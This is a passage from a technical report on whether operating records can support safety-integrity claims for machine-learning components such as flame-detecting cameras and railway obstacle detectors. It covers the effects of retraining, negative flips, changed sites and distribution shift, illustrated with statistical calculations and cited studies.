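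The maker also has to keep the test fires out of the training data. If the network misses one and the maker retrains it on the pictures, the series becomes part of development and is no longer an independent test. Replaying recorded fires is cheaper than lighting new ones, but the maker has to keep the recordings out of the training data too, and a recording from another camera may differ in colour or sharpness.

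Staged fires can therefore support a performance claim, but only for the conditions the tests represent. They are most useful alongside an operating record, because a modest number of real fires can show whether the camera performs as well in pump halls as it did on the test ground.

### Why the highest levels seem out of reach

For most life-critical software, there is no way to shorten the operating time needed. Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated that a system with a failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours would average ten billion hours between failures. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

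They also examined whether debugging could shorten the test. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If this trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take 340,000 years to appear at ten inputs a second.

Running redundant versions of a program seemed to offer a way around the problem. Suppose three versions vote once a second, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli could say only that the probability of failure in an hour is between zero and about 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Networks trained on similar images could easily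 share mistakes in the same way.

The argument assumes that the software is a black box with a constant failure probability per input, and that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. It concerns failure rates below one in ten million hours, which correspond to SIL 3 and SIL 4. Butler and Finelli placed SIL 1 and SIL 2 in a region of moderate reliability, where measuring the failure rate is feasible.

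Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what a clean record should lead an assessor to expect. They assumed a constant failure rate and an assessor with no prior opinion about it. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further *t* hours is

*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A record of 1,000 hours without failure gives an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and only a one-in-ten chance of another 9,000. An even chance of another billion hours requires a record of a billion hours. Prior evidence can reduce the record needed, but only if that evidence is very strong. In one example, an assessor who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours must in effect believe that before the test begins.

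Their data on debugging also show diminishing returns. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Such targets are meaningful, and some systems may meet them. Littlewood and Strigini note that at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They also mention American telephone switches, for which records from many installed copies reportedly showed no more than three minutes of downtime a year, as required. The difficulty is that engineers can't establish before a system enters service that it meets such a target. A large fleet can provide the evidence later, but only after its passengers have been exposed to the risk.

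Daniels and Tudor accept that these statistical models cannot, in general, demonstrate ultra-high reliability, but they consider the outlook less bleak than it seemed in 1993 because of the safety record of airliner software. When they wrote, that record covered nearly 30 years and a world fleet of about 27,000 jets. However, the software was built using a development process that developers cannot follow for a trained network.

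Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. They found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers do. Human drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives the required distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover it, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

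This result assumes that deaths occur at a steady rate per mile and that the cars and roads stay the same. A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the distance in about seven weeks, but seven weeks of summer driving would include no snow. Counting injuries or minor collisions would reduce the mileage needed, because they are much more common than deaths. Engineers would then have to know the ratio of these events to deaths, and Short could estimate the same kind of ratio for railway signals only to within a factor of ten.

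## Does the record carry over to a retrained version?

The record usually does not carry over, because the figures for failure-free operation are valid only if the component stays the same throughout, and retraining changes its parameters and some of its mistakes. A maker can still reuse some of the data it collected, especially recordings of real fires or obstacles, but it needs new evidence that the retrained version handles them correctly.

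### What counts as a change

Schäbe and Braband usually treat a component as a different one after a bug fix, because changing the software can change the failure rate, which their model assumes is constant. Reliability-growth models, such as the one Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome used for bought-in software, allow the rate to vary. But they assume that a developer removes one fault and leaves the rest of the program alone, which is not how retraining works.

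Morikawa and Matsubara apply the rule more literally, holding that the software binary (the machine code the processor runs) and the microprocessor must both be identical throughout the record. On that reading, even recompiling the same source code with a newer compiler could start a new record.

Some changes are nevertheless much easier to assess than others:

| Change | What differs | What may still apply |
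|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with or without new data | Potentially every parameter | Recordings of past demands, for replay |
| Compression | Parameters rounded or removed | Recordings of past demands, for replay |
| New compiler or chip | Order and precision of the arithmetic | Most of the record, if replayed inputs give the same decisions |
| New camera | Every image that enters the network | Depends on how similar the images are |
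| Changed alarm threshold | One number | Either the detections or the absence of false alarms |

Engineers can predict part of the effect of changing the alarm threshold exactly. Suppose the flame camera's network gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the camera sounds the alarm when the score is above 0.8. If the maker lowers the threshold to 0.7, every fire that scored above 0.8 will still trigger the alarm. The record of detected fires remains valid, but the record of false alarms does not. If the maker raises the threshold, the reverse is true.

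A new chip may round numbers differently, which can shift the scores slightly. This can change the decision only for images that score close to the threshold, and engineers can check for changed decisions by running stored images on both chips. Compression makes a network smaller and faster, but it can shift the scores more. Retraining is the hardest change to assess because the new scores may not be close to the old ones.

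### Why a small correction is hard to confine

When the flame camera's maker adds welding arcs to the training data, the whole network changes. Training lowers the average error over all the pictures, so the network's answer for any particular picture may change.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) explains that many different sets of parameters give about the same average error. It compares two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If each network was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would introduce new mistakes on 5.2% of the test images without changing the average error.

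Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that engineers cannot analyse the impact of retraining in fine detail and so must revalidate the whole system each time. They score proven in use worst for the work required after retraining, and a separate safety monitor best, because with a monitor engineers need only repeat the integration test.

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) tries to measure how far a correction spreads. Its experiments train a language model on a new fact, then test it on other facts at five distances from the new one, measured by the number of links between them. The tests include only facts the model got right before the update, plus 50 unrelated questions to check for general damage. The camera's maker could copy this design by testing small flames and low sun after adding the welding arcs. However, the design relies on known links between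 facts, and nobody has mapped which scenes a network treats as related.

### Better on average, with new mistakes

Yan and colleagues use the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Their negative flip rate is the share of all test inputs for which this happens. They measured it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

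| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design and data, new training run | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Larger network | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| Twice as many training images per category | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| Twice as many images, starting from the old parameters | 28.58% | 24.92% | 3.28% |

In the third row, the update corrected mistakes on about 8.9% of the images and introduced mistakes on about 4%. Accuracy rose by almost five percentage points, but about one in six of the new network's mistakes were on images the old network had classified correctly. Starting from the old parameters reduced these negative flips only slightly. They also occurred on training images, so including an image in the training data does not guarantee that a later version will classify it correctly.

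Adding categories can be particularly disruptive because the network has to fit more of them into the same space, which shrinks the margins between them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) reports one update in which the error rate on the original categories fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the images went from being classified correctly to incorrectly. A maker that retrained its flame camera to recognise smoke as well would face the same risk.

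Large language models show a similar pattern. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examined five updates within families of open models. On a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems that were counted. Each new version failed on 10 to 17 problems that its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% of the predecessor's successes.

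These networks make far more mistakes than any safety function could tolerate, so the percentages do not apply to a flame camera. The negative flip rate cannot exceed the new version's error rate, so a camera that misses one fire in 1,000 can have negative flips on at most one fire in 1,000. But to rely on this limit, a maker would first have to show that the new version misses so few fires, which it had hoped to avoid by citing the old record.

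Part of the record could still apply to the new version if engineers knew which inputs the update affected. Yan and colleagues found that the networks tended to be uncertain about flipped images, but uncertainty did not clearly separate these images from the rest. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including the new model's confidence and the difference between the two models' outputs. No sign worked best for every task and every update. An engineer therefore can't reliably mark some fires in the record as unaffected and discard the others.

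Tests on ordinary images can also miss a loss of robustness, which *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats as a separate kind of regression. The new network may still classify an image correctly but misclassify it after a small deliberate alteration that did not change the old network's output.

Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new network to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. With this method, Yan and colleagues cut the flip rate of a repeated training run from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. When they also doubled the training images, the method reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. Groups of 16 networks that averaged their outputs had a flip rate of 1.70% but needed about 16 times as much computing.

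None of these methods guarantees that an update will cause no flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Xie et al., 2026) first sets a strict limit, requiring the flip rate to be zero or below a fixed value. It then relaxes that limit into an extra training term, which encourages the network to keep its correct answers but does not force it to. Even a measured flip rate of zero would apply only to the inputs tested.

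### How much evidence each version can collect

If every update starts a new record, the update schedule limits what a fleet can show. Suppose 1,000 units run continuously and the maker updates them every eight weeks. Each version then accumulates

1,000 × 56 days × 24 hours = 1.344 million hours

If 1,000 units run continuously for eight weeks with no failures, they accumulate about 1.34 million hours. That is more than the 300,000 hours needed for SIL 1 at 95% confidence but less than half of the 3 million needed for SIL 2. To reach SIL 2, the maker would need to run about 2,230 units for eight weeks or keep 1,000 units on the same version for almost 18 weeks.

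The evidence would also arrive late. With 2,230 units, the maker would complete the SIL 2 record on the day it replaced the version. To complete it halfway through each version's service, the maker would need about 4,460 units, and every version would still run for its first four weeks without sufficient evidence.

For flame cameras, the evidence is counted in fires rather than operating hours. With one fire every five years in each of 1,000 pump halls, a version would be exposed to about 31 fires in eight weeks, barely more than the 29 needed for SIL 1. Reaching 299 fires in that time would take about 9,700 halls.

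A year of operation by 1,000 units gives 8.76 million hours, which looks like plenty for SIL 2. But if those hours are spread over several versions, the total limits only the versions' average failure rate, weighted by their time in service. If the latest version fails once in 100,000 hours, ten times the SIL 2 limit, a failure would probably occur within weeks. If it fails once in a million hours, the most that SIL 2 allows, it has a 26% chance of getting through its eight weeks without a failure, however good its predecessors' record.

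Earlier versions can still provide evidence about the maker's development process. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes models that treat the failure rates of similar systems as random draws from a common distribution. An assessor estimates that distribution from the systems' records and uses it to predict the next system's failure rate. The nuclear industry has used such models, but they require the assessor to state detailed prior beliefs and to show that the systems are similar enough.

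When a fleet is updated often, the sample size is the number of versions, not the hours of operation. Even if seven consecutive versions were all acceptable, as many as 35% of the maker's updates could still be unacceptable, at 95% confidence. With an update every eight weeks, collecting those seven results takes more than a year.

### What if the new version is probably better?

Engineers often argue that a replacement needs less evidence because it is at least as good as the system it replaces. French railway law has a similar principle called "globally at least equivalent". Littlewood and colleagues modelled this argument mathematically to find out how much credit it can justify. They assume that the old and new systems do the same job in the same environment, and that the assessor has confidence *c* that the new system's PFD is no higher than the old one's.

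Their method is deliberately cautious. The assessor states only the beliefs that he or she can defend, and the method finds the worst expected PFD compatible with those beliefs. If the old system's PFD is known to be *p*, the worst expected PFD for the new system before any testing is

1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*

With *p* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.9, the result is about 0.10, a hundred times worse than the old system, because the 10% doubt allows for a new system that fails on every demand. Testing soon rules out a system that bad, and the inherited credit then becomes useful. If the assessor is 99% confident that the old PFD was at most 0.001 and 90% confident that the new one is no higher, ten demands without a failure reduce the worst expected PFD to 0.0051, which is within the SIL 2 range.

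An assessor who ignored the old system's record and considered every PFD equally likely would still expect a PFD of 0.083 after those ten demands. After 1,000 demands, however, both assessors would expect a PFD of about 0.001. The old record is therefore most useful when there is little evidence about the new version itself.

The credit is also limited because the new system might be only as good as the old one. With only these beliefs about the old system, no number of successful demands can bring the worst case below 0.001. If a flame camera's record only just supported SIL 2, it could not support a SIL 2 claim with any margin for the retrained version. To support 99% confidence in a PFD of 0.001, the old camera would have needed about 4,600 detected fires, or 23 years of reports from 1,000 pump halls.

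The floor disappears if the assessor can assign some probability to the old system having no faults, but that is not plausible for a network that recognises flames.

When the assessor holds more detailed beliefs about the old system, taking credit for its record can require more testing than ignoring it. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, an assessor with 90% confidence in the improvement needs 100,000 failure-free demands to claim a PFD of 0.000114. The standard formula, which ignores the old system, needs about 40,400 at 99% confidence. If the assessor is certain of the improvement, 100,000 demands support a claim of 0.0000263, for which the standard formula needs about 175,000. The comparison is not exact, because the assessor's figure is an expected value and the standard formula gives a confidence limit, but it shows how much the result depends on any remaining doubt about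 the improvement.

### Why certainty that the new version is better isn't enough

Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic to apply beliefs about the old system to the new one and then update them with new tests, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is better.

Suppose, for example, that an assessor thinks the old camera's PFD is either 0.0001 or 0.1, with equal probability. If the new camera has the same two possible values, 100 detected fires almost rule out 0.1, because a camera with that PFD would rarely detect 100 fires in a row. The expected PFD falls to about 0.0001.

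Now suppose the new camera is better in the bad case, with a PFD of 0.01 instead of 0.1. It would then have a 37% chance of detecting all 100 fires, so passing the tests does much less to rule out the bad case. The expected PFD after the same tests is about 0.0028, which is 27 times higher than when the bad-case PFD was 0.1.

Certainty would also be hard to justify for a retrained network. A few negative flips do not prevent the new version from having a lower PFD, because *c* concerns the average over all demands. But the maker has to estimate that average from a limited number of fires. Suppose it replays 1,000 recorded fires. The old version missed three, and the new version detects those three but misses one that the old version detected. If both versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur 31% of the time, which is the chance of getting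 at least three heads in four coin tosses.

### Ways to keep some of the evidence

The most reusable part of an operating record may be its inputs. If a group of plants has stored video of 299 independent fires, the maker can run a new version on all of it in an afternoon instead of waiting 18 months for new fires. If the new version detects every fire, the result supports a PFD below 0.01 without relying on the previous version's performance.

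Comparing the two versions would not by itself reduce the testing needed. The new PFD is at most the old PFD plus the negative flip rate, so a maker could limit each separately. But showing that the flip rate is below 0.01 takes 299 fires without a flip, as many as testing the new version directly.

The recordings must match the current camera, stay out of the training data, and include fires that the old version missed. If the camera saved video only after raising an alarm, those missed fires won't be in the recordings. Reusing the recordings also weakens the test. If the maker tries ten candidate versions, each with a PFD of exactly 0.01, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes, provided their mistakes are independent.

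The maker could also keep the old version running beside the new one and raise the alarm if either detects a flame. Any fire that the old version would have detected still triggers the alarm, so its record of detections still applies to the combined system. Littlewood and colleagues make a similar point about adding safety checks to an existing system, but warn that the addition may introduce a design fault. The maker would have to show that the new version does not slow down or disturb the old one. The plant would also have to accept the false alarms of both versions, and the arrangement becomes clumsy after several updates.

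Developers can organise this evidence into an argument for change over time. In work for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments. The template for updates has three main claims: the agreed changes are adequate, the developers implement and deploy them correctly, and the organisation can manage further changes safely. Every change also requires a review of the safety case.

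For a retrained component, the templates call for regression tests to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. They also list reasons for doubt that retesting may not fully remove, such as the difficulty of choosing test cases for a modified network. One suggested remedy is a staged roll-out, in which a few units receive the update first. If 100 units ran the new version for four weeks without a failure, they would provide 67,200 hours of operation. This would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 22,000 hours at 95% confidence. Such a trial would expose a gross fault, but the bound falls well short of SIL 1. The templates therefore help an assessor see what is missing, but they don't specify how much credit the old record can contribute.

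### The cost of holding back an improvement

Freezing the network avoids all these difficulties and lets a maker keep adding to one record for years. But this assumes that the surroundings stay the same and that the faults already in the network are tolerable. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that not updating can be riskier than updating, for example after someone discovers a critical flaw.

Suppose the frozen flame camera misses one fire in 100 and a retrained version probably misses one in 200. With 200 fires a year across 1,000 pump halls, the old version would miss two a year and the new version one. If the maker withholds the update for 18 months to complete the old version's record, the cameras can be expected to miss one or two more fires than they would with the update.

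The retrained version might also have a hidden fault that makes it miss one fire in 50, or four a year. Updating would then catch one more fire a year if the fault is absent and miss two more if it is present, so updating is better on average if the chance of such a fault is below one in three. A maker could reasonably be that confident after a good set of replayed fires, though that confidence would be far too low for a SIL claim.

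A strict rule that a record counts only for the identical version can keep a worse camera in service because its record is longer. A maker that finds a serious flaw should correct it, reduce its claim to what the new version's evidence supports, and have the plant add other protection until the new version has built up enough of a record.

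## Does the record carry over to a new site or changed conditions?

A record carries over to a new site only as far as the conditions there resemble the ones it covers, which is why the standards require similar operating profiles and surroundings. If a condition in the record occurs more often at the new site, engineers can recalculate the limit on the probability of failure on demand (PFD), although it may be many times higher. If the site has a condition that never occurred in the record, engineers can't derive a limit for that condition from the record. For a learned component, it is also hard to tell whether two sites are similar, because nobody knows exactly which features of its surroundings the component relies on.

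### How Ariane 5 left the range of its record

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the official accident report, traces the loss of the rocket to a calculation carried over from Ariane 4. The calculation aligned the navigation unit before lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it continued for about 40 seconds into the flight so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because engineers did not want to change software that worked well.

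The developers had identified seven variables that might become too large for the code to convert. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. One of the three depended on horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. That variable exceeded its limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

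This failure was practically impossible on Ariane 4's path, where the variable could not reach the limit, but practically certain on Ariane 5's. A thousand more Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault. Schäbe and Braband assume 116 error-free missions for the unit, including flights after the accident. At 95% confidence, that record would give an upper bound of about one in 39 on the probability of failure per flight, but only for flights like Ariane 4's.

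The project had data on Ariane 5's trajectory, which differed from Ariane 4's, but its partners agreed to leave the data out of the navigation unit's specification. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. The large system simulations did not expose it because they used a software model instead of the real units, a choice made partly because the units were already qualified. The Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the units.

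### Why similarity is harder to judge for a network

Ariane's engineers could have compared the two rockets because the quantity that mattered had a name and a predicted value. A plant that moves the flame camera to another pump hall can compare the distance to the pumps, the lighting, the fuels and the amount of steam, but the network may also depend on something the plant wouldn't think to compare, such as the colour of a wall.

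*Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) shows how large the effect can be in factory inspection. The experiment used MVTec AD, a standard collection of product pictures in which networks have to find defects. It kept the products and their defects but replaced the backgrounds with random textures. Performance fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and the ranking of the methods sometimes changed. Few moves between real sites would alter the background this drastically, but a human inspector would not treat a product as different because its background had changed.

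Changes that people find striking can also have little effect on a network's performance, so engineers may overestimate the effect of a change as well as underestimate it. A description of two sites is therefore weak evidence that they are similar for a learned component. The plant needs to test the component under the new conditions, and for the flame camera that means using test fires as well as ordinary video.

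### Three ways in which conditions can change

Known conditions may become more or less frequent. Suppose a maker collects a camera's record mostly at dry inland sites, then sells the camera to a port where fog is common. The record contains some fog, so it still has relevant evidence, but fog makes up a smaller share of the record than it will of the camera's use at the port.

A new condition may also appear. If none of the old sites had snow, the record gives no evidence of how the camera performs in it. Ariane 5 was such a case, because its horizontal velocity was outside the range in which the software had previously flown.

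Finally, the correct answer may change while the picture stays the same. Any visible flame at the old plant was a fire, but the new plant has a furnace whose burner is visible through an inspection window, and the camera should ignore that flame. Similarly, a person standing a metre from the rails is normal beside a tram line but may be a reason to brake on a main line. Machine-learning researchers call this concept shift, whereas a change in the inputs alone is covariate shift.

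If the correct answer for an input changes, past successes may count as failures. If the maker has kept the recordings, people can relabel them under the new rules and recount. Reweighting the old results cannot correct the count, because those results were judged under the old rules.

### How much accuracy natural changes cost

Some of the best measurements of natural change in industrial vision involve lighting. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced eight inspection tasks with more than 8,000 pictures. The dataset, which the machine-vision company MVTec distributes, includes test pictures of the same scenes under regular and varied lighting. These lighting changes are real, so they are closer to a change of site than digital distortion is.

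*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares two variants of one inspection network on these pictures. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective item gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would give 50%. It also reports AU-PRO, which measures how well the network locates the defect within the picture. The table gives the change from regular lighting in percentage points.

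| Lighting | Ranking, variant 1 | Ranking, variant 2 | Locating, variant 1 | Locating, variant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | +0.73 | +1.11 | −0.28 | +0.49 |
| Shift 1 | −5.07 | −1.72 | −4.28 | −9.26 |
| Shift 2 | −0.24 | −0.15 | +0.46 | −3.40 |
| Shift 3 | −6.72 | −2.53 | −1.43 | −5.90 |

Overexposure, which a person would notice at once, barely reduced accuracy. Under Shift 1, variant 2 lost less accuracy than variant 1 in ranking pictures but more than twice as much in locating defects. An engineer therefore can't classify a lighting change as harmless without knowing the network and the task. The numbers come from one training run of each variant, and the numbered shifts differ between products, so the smallest differences may mean little.

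These scores also miss one possible drop in performance, because each is calculated by comparing only pictures taken under the same lighting. A safety function normally has one alarm threshold for all conditions. If darkness raises every anomaly score, a dark picture of a sound product may score higher than a bright picture of a defective one. No single threshold can then separate the two, even if the network ranks the dark pictures correctly relative to each other.

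*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) measures the two effects separately. When the test mixed capture conditions, CSAD lost 29.6 points of AUROC, 22.7 of them because it distinguished normal from anomalous inputs less well within a condition. SALAD lost 34.1 points, 23.3 of them because its scores shifted between conditions. Setting a separate threshold for each condition could recover only the loss from shifting scores. A third method lost just 0.8 points, so large losses are not inevitable.

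Simulated changes can give a very different impression. In *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025), one method's AUROC fell from 91.6% on clean pictures to an average of 57.1% under four artificial corruptions, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The methods and pictures differ from those in the lighting experiment, so the results are not directly comparable. Even so, a maker should not assume that the loss under digital blur predicts the loss in fog at a real port.

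Railway evidence is thinner. Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi (2026), in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems*, reviewed 68 studies and concluded that models trained under particular operating conditions often fail to generalise to other fleets or routes. They also found that good results from laboratories and simulations frequently do not transfer to service. The field has no common method for training on one dataset and testing on another, so it is hard to estimate how much performance typically drops. *SynRailObs* (2025) also describes a significant drop in obstacle detection under distribution shift.

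The available pictures are part of the problem. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* that all 12,205 pictures in one public dataset of people near the track come from the same location. Their own benchmark takes its training and test pictures from different places. This is the right kind of test for a train detector that will move to another line, although the object and track test set has only 500 pictures.

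### A clean record with little fog

The effect of a different weather mix can be calculated. Suppose outdoor flame cameras have detected all of 10,000 independent fires, 9,900 in clear air and 100 in fog. (This would take 50 years at the earlier rate of 200 fires a year, but the round number simplifies the arithmetic.) Pooling the fires gives a 95% limit on the PFD of about 0.0003, which is within SIL 3.

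| Condition | Fires, all detected | 95% limit on PFD | Share at old sites | Share at new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 9,900 | 0.0003 | 99% | 70% |
| Fog | 100 | 0.0295 | 1% | 30% |

At the new site, 30% of fires occur in fog. Weighting the two limits by their new shares gives

0.7 × 0.0003 + 0.3 × 0.0295 ≈ 0.009

This is thirty times worse than the pooled limit and falls in SIL 2 instead of SIL 3, although the camera has not changed. Two separate 95% limits both hold with only about 90% confidence, but a joint calculation at 95% gives 0.0089, so the difference hardly matters here.

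The higher limit allows for a camera that performs worse at the new site. A camera that never misses a fire in clear air but misses one in 100 in fog has a 37% chance of producing this clean record. Its PFD would be 0.0001 at the old sites and 0.003 at the new one.

Recording more fires in clear air would barely help. Even with 100,000 of them, the limit at the new site would stay near 0.009, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 fires in fog. To support SIL 3 at the new site, the maker would need about 1,140 fires in fog, all detected. The record would also stop supporting SIL 3 after a much smaller change in the weather, because the weighted limit passes 0.001 when 2.4% of fires occur in fog.

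If a condition is absent from the record, the PFD under that condition could be anything up to 1. Suppose 2% of fires at the new site occur in snow and the record contains no fires in snow. The camera might miss every snow fire at the new site, so the record cannot support an overall PFD below 0.02, which is SIL 1. If none of 10,000 fires at the old sites occurred in snow, then at 95% confidence at most about 3 in 10,000 fires there occur in snow, and the pooled limit already allows for that. But this frequency does not apply to the new site, where snow is more common.

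Dividing the record more finely quickly leaves little evidence in each part. Five conditions that can each be present or absent, such as fog, darkness or rain, have 32 combinations. If the 10,000 fires were spread evenly, each combination would have about 312, barely more than the 299 needed for SIL 2. Real fires would be spread unevenly, and many combinations would have very few or none.

### Dividing the inputs into thousands of cells

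Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the same kind of weighted sum with thousands of small regions, or cells, instead of two kinds of weather. The group includes Zhao, who worked with Salako on dependent tests. Their model estimates the probability *p* that a network misclassifies the next random input:

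*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*p*ₘ

Here *w*ᵢ is the share of operational inputs that fall in cell *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the probability of an error within that cell. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells smaller than the distance between the closest two examples with different correct answers. Everything in one cell should then have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate the weight of each cell by smoothing the collected operational data into a continuous distribution.
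3. Test the network on random inputs within each cell to estimate its error probability there.
4. Add up the weighted results and combine their uncertainties into an upper bound.

Siemens Mobility had set a challenge that suits the method well, in which a network must sort points in a square into two classes. Dong and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 cells. Pictures have far too many pixels to divide this way, so the group used a second network to compress each picture into 8 or 16 numbers and estimated the weights from those. They then tested small changes to the pixels in a sample of pictures. They also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered pictures to make a network more robust.

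| Network | Errors on test data | Estimated probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Small photographs, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, adversarial training nearly doubled the errors in the ordinary test but reduced the model's estimate of the probability of error by more than two-thirds, because the network coped much better with small changes. If such changes were rare in the operating record but common at the new site, the record would favour the wrong network.

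The low estimates need more caution. If the test data follow the operational profile, the test error estimates the same probability, and for the digits the test error is 50 times higher than the low estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute their low result to very uneven weights. Their sample is also the whole collection of 70,000 digits, including the 60,000 used to train the network. An assessor should ask for an explanation of the gap before accepting the lower number.

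Cells without data are another weak point. For the points in a square, the group took the network's most frequent answer in each empty cell as correct. If the network is consistently wrong in such a cell, the calculation therefore counts its answers as right. The group acknowledges that this is a strong assumption where a network has regions of very poor performance. Such regions are the main worry at a new site.

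The published upper bound for the square, 0.004899, also looks too tight, because it is barely above the estimate of 0.004891. The group's formula gives this value only if the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the bound should be about 0.0088.

Other tests of the model used more realistic equipment. In a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, adversarial training lowered the estimated error probability, but average precision, a common score for object detection, also fell from 0.92 to 0.85. On a real ground robot that read five traffic signs, it fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and the group warns that such a large loss can make the network less reliable overall. For a medical decision tool with 11 inputs, the model's estimate agreed with a direct estimate from 100,000 random samples. This is a useful check on the method, but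 a camera produces far more than 11 inputs.

The model is attractive for a new site because engineers could keep the error probabilities and estimate only new weights, without labelling the pictures. But the flame camera's PFD depends on the mix of fires, and ordinary pictures from a pump hall show no fires. The compression step could also hide a relevant difference. In the underwater study, it kept the objects recognisable but blurred the background, which the group considered less important. If the network relied on the background, the weights might not reflect a change there.

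Dong and colleagues acknowledge several other assumptions. One is that the estimates for different cells are independent, which they call hard to justify in practice. For images, they also ignore the uncertainty in the weights and in each cell's error probability. The model is better suited to identifying which conditions dominate the risk than to supplying a PFD for a SIL claim.

### Can a shift detector protect the claim?

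A shift detector is a program that warns when live inputs differ from those the evidence is based on. Plant operators could use one to learn that the record no longer applies. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the operational profile from live data and using a change-point detector to catch sudden changes.

Slow or modest changes are harder to detect. In the fog example, the SIL 3 claim fails if the share of fires in fog rises from 1% to 2.4%. If foggy days increase in the same proportion, they go from about 3.7 to 8.8 a year. A monitor that warns once a year has had eight foggy days would then give a false warning in about 3% of normal years and miss the change in about 35% of the years after it, assuming foggy days occur independently. Foggy days tend to come in spells, which would make the monitor less reliable.

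The rarity of fires creates a further difficulty for the flame camera. Suppose the plant switches one pump from petrol to a fuel that burns with a paler flame. The hall looks the same, so a shift detector monitoring the live video cannot detect the change until a fire breaks out. A detector that compares only inputs also cannot detect that the correct answer has changed. The plant has to handle both cases through its ordinary change-management procedures, by checking whether each modification affects what the camera must recognise.

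Even a large difference in the pictures doesn't reliably show that the camera will perform worse. Overexposure would probably trigger a shift detector, yet it did little harm in the lighting experiment. A fire is also an unusual input, because nearly all of the camera's normal pictures contain no flames. A detector that switched the camera off whenever a picture looked unfamiliar could therefore disable it during a fire.

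*ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) describes a method meant to separate changed conditions from real defects. In a test with natural changes, one version ranked a defective item above a sound one in about 73% of pairs. The method splits the signal into parts, but according to the paper these do not necessarily correspond to "shift" and "defect".

A shift detector also needs its own evidence. Suppose that in 90% of fires in fog, the detector recognises the fog in time for another safeguard to take over, and that safeguard never fails. Only 3% of all fires at the new site would then depend on the camera in fog. If the camera performs no worse in the fog that the detector misses than in other fog, the 95% limit falls from 0.009 to about 0.0011, close to SIL 3.

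That condition may not hold, because both programs could have trouble with the same pictures, such as thin fog at dusk. Of the 100 fires in fog in the record, only about 10 would be in fog that the detector misses. With only ten detected fires, the upper limit on the camera's PFD in such fog is 0.26, and the overall limit is then about 0.008, hardly better than without the detector. To claim the larger benefit, the maker would need a record of many more fires in such fog.

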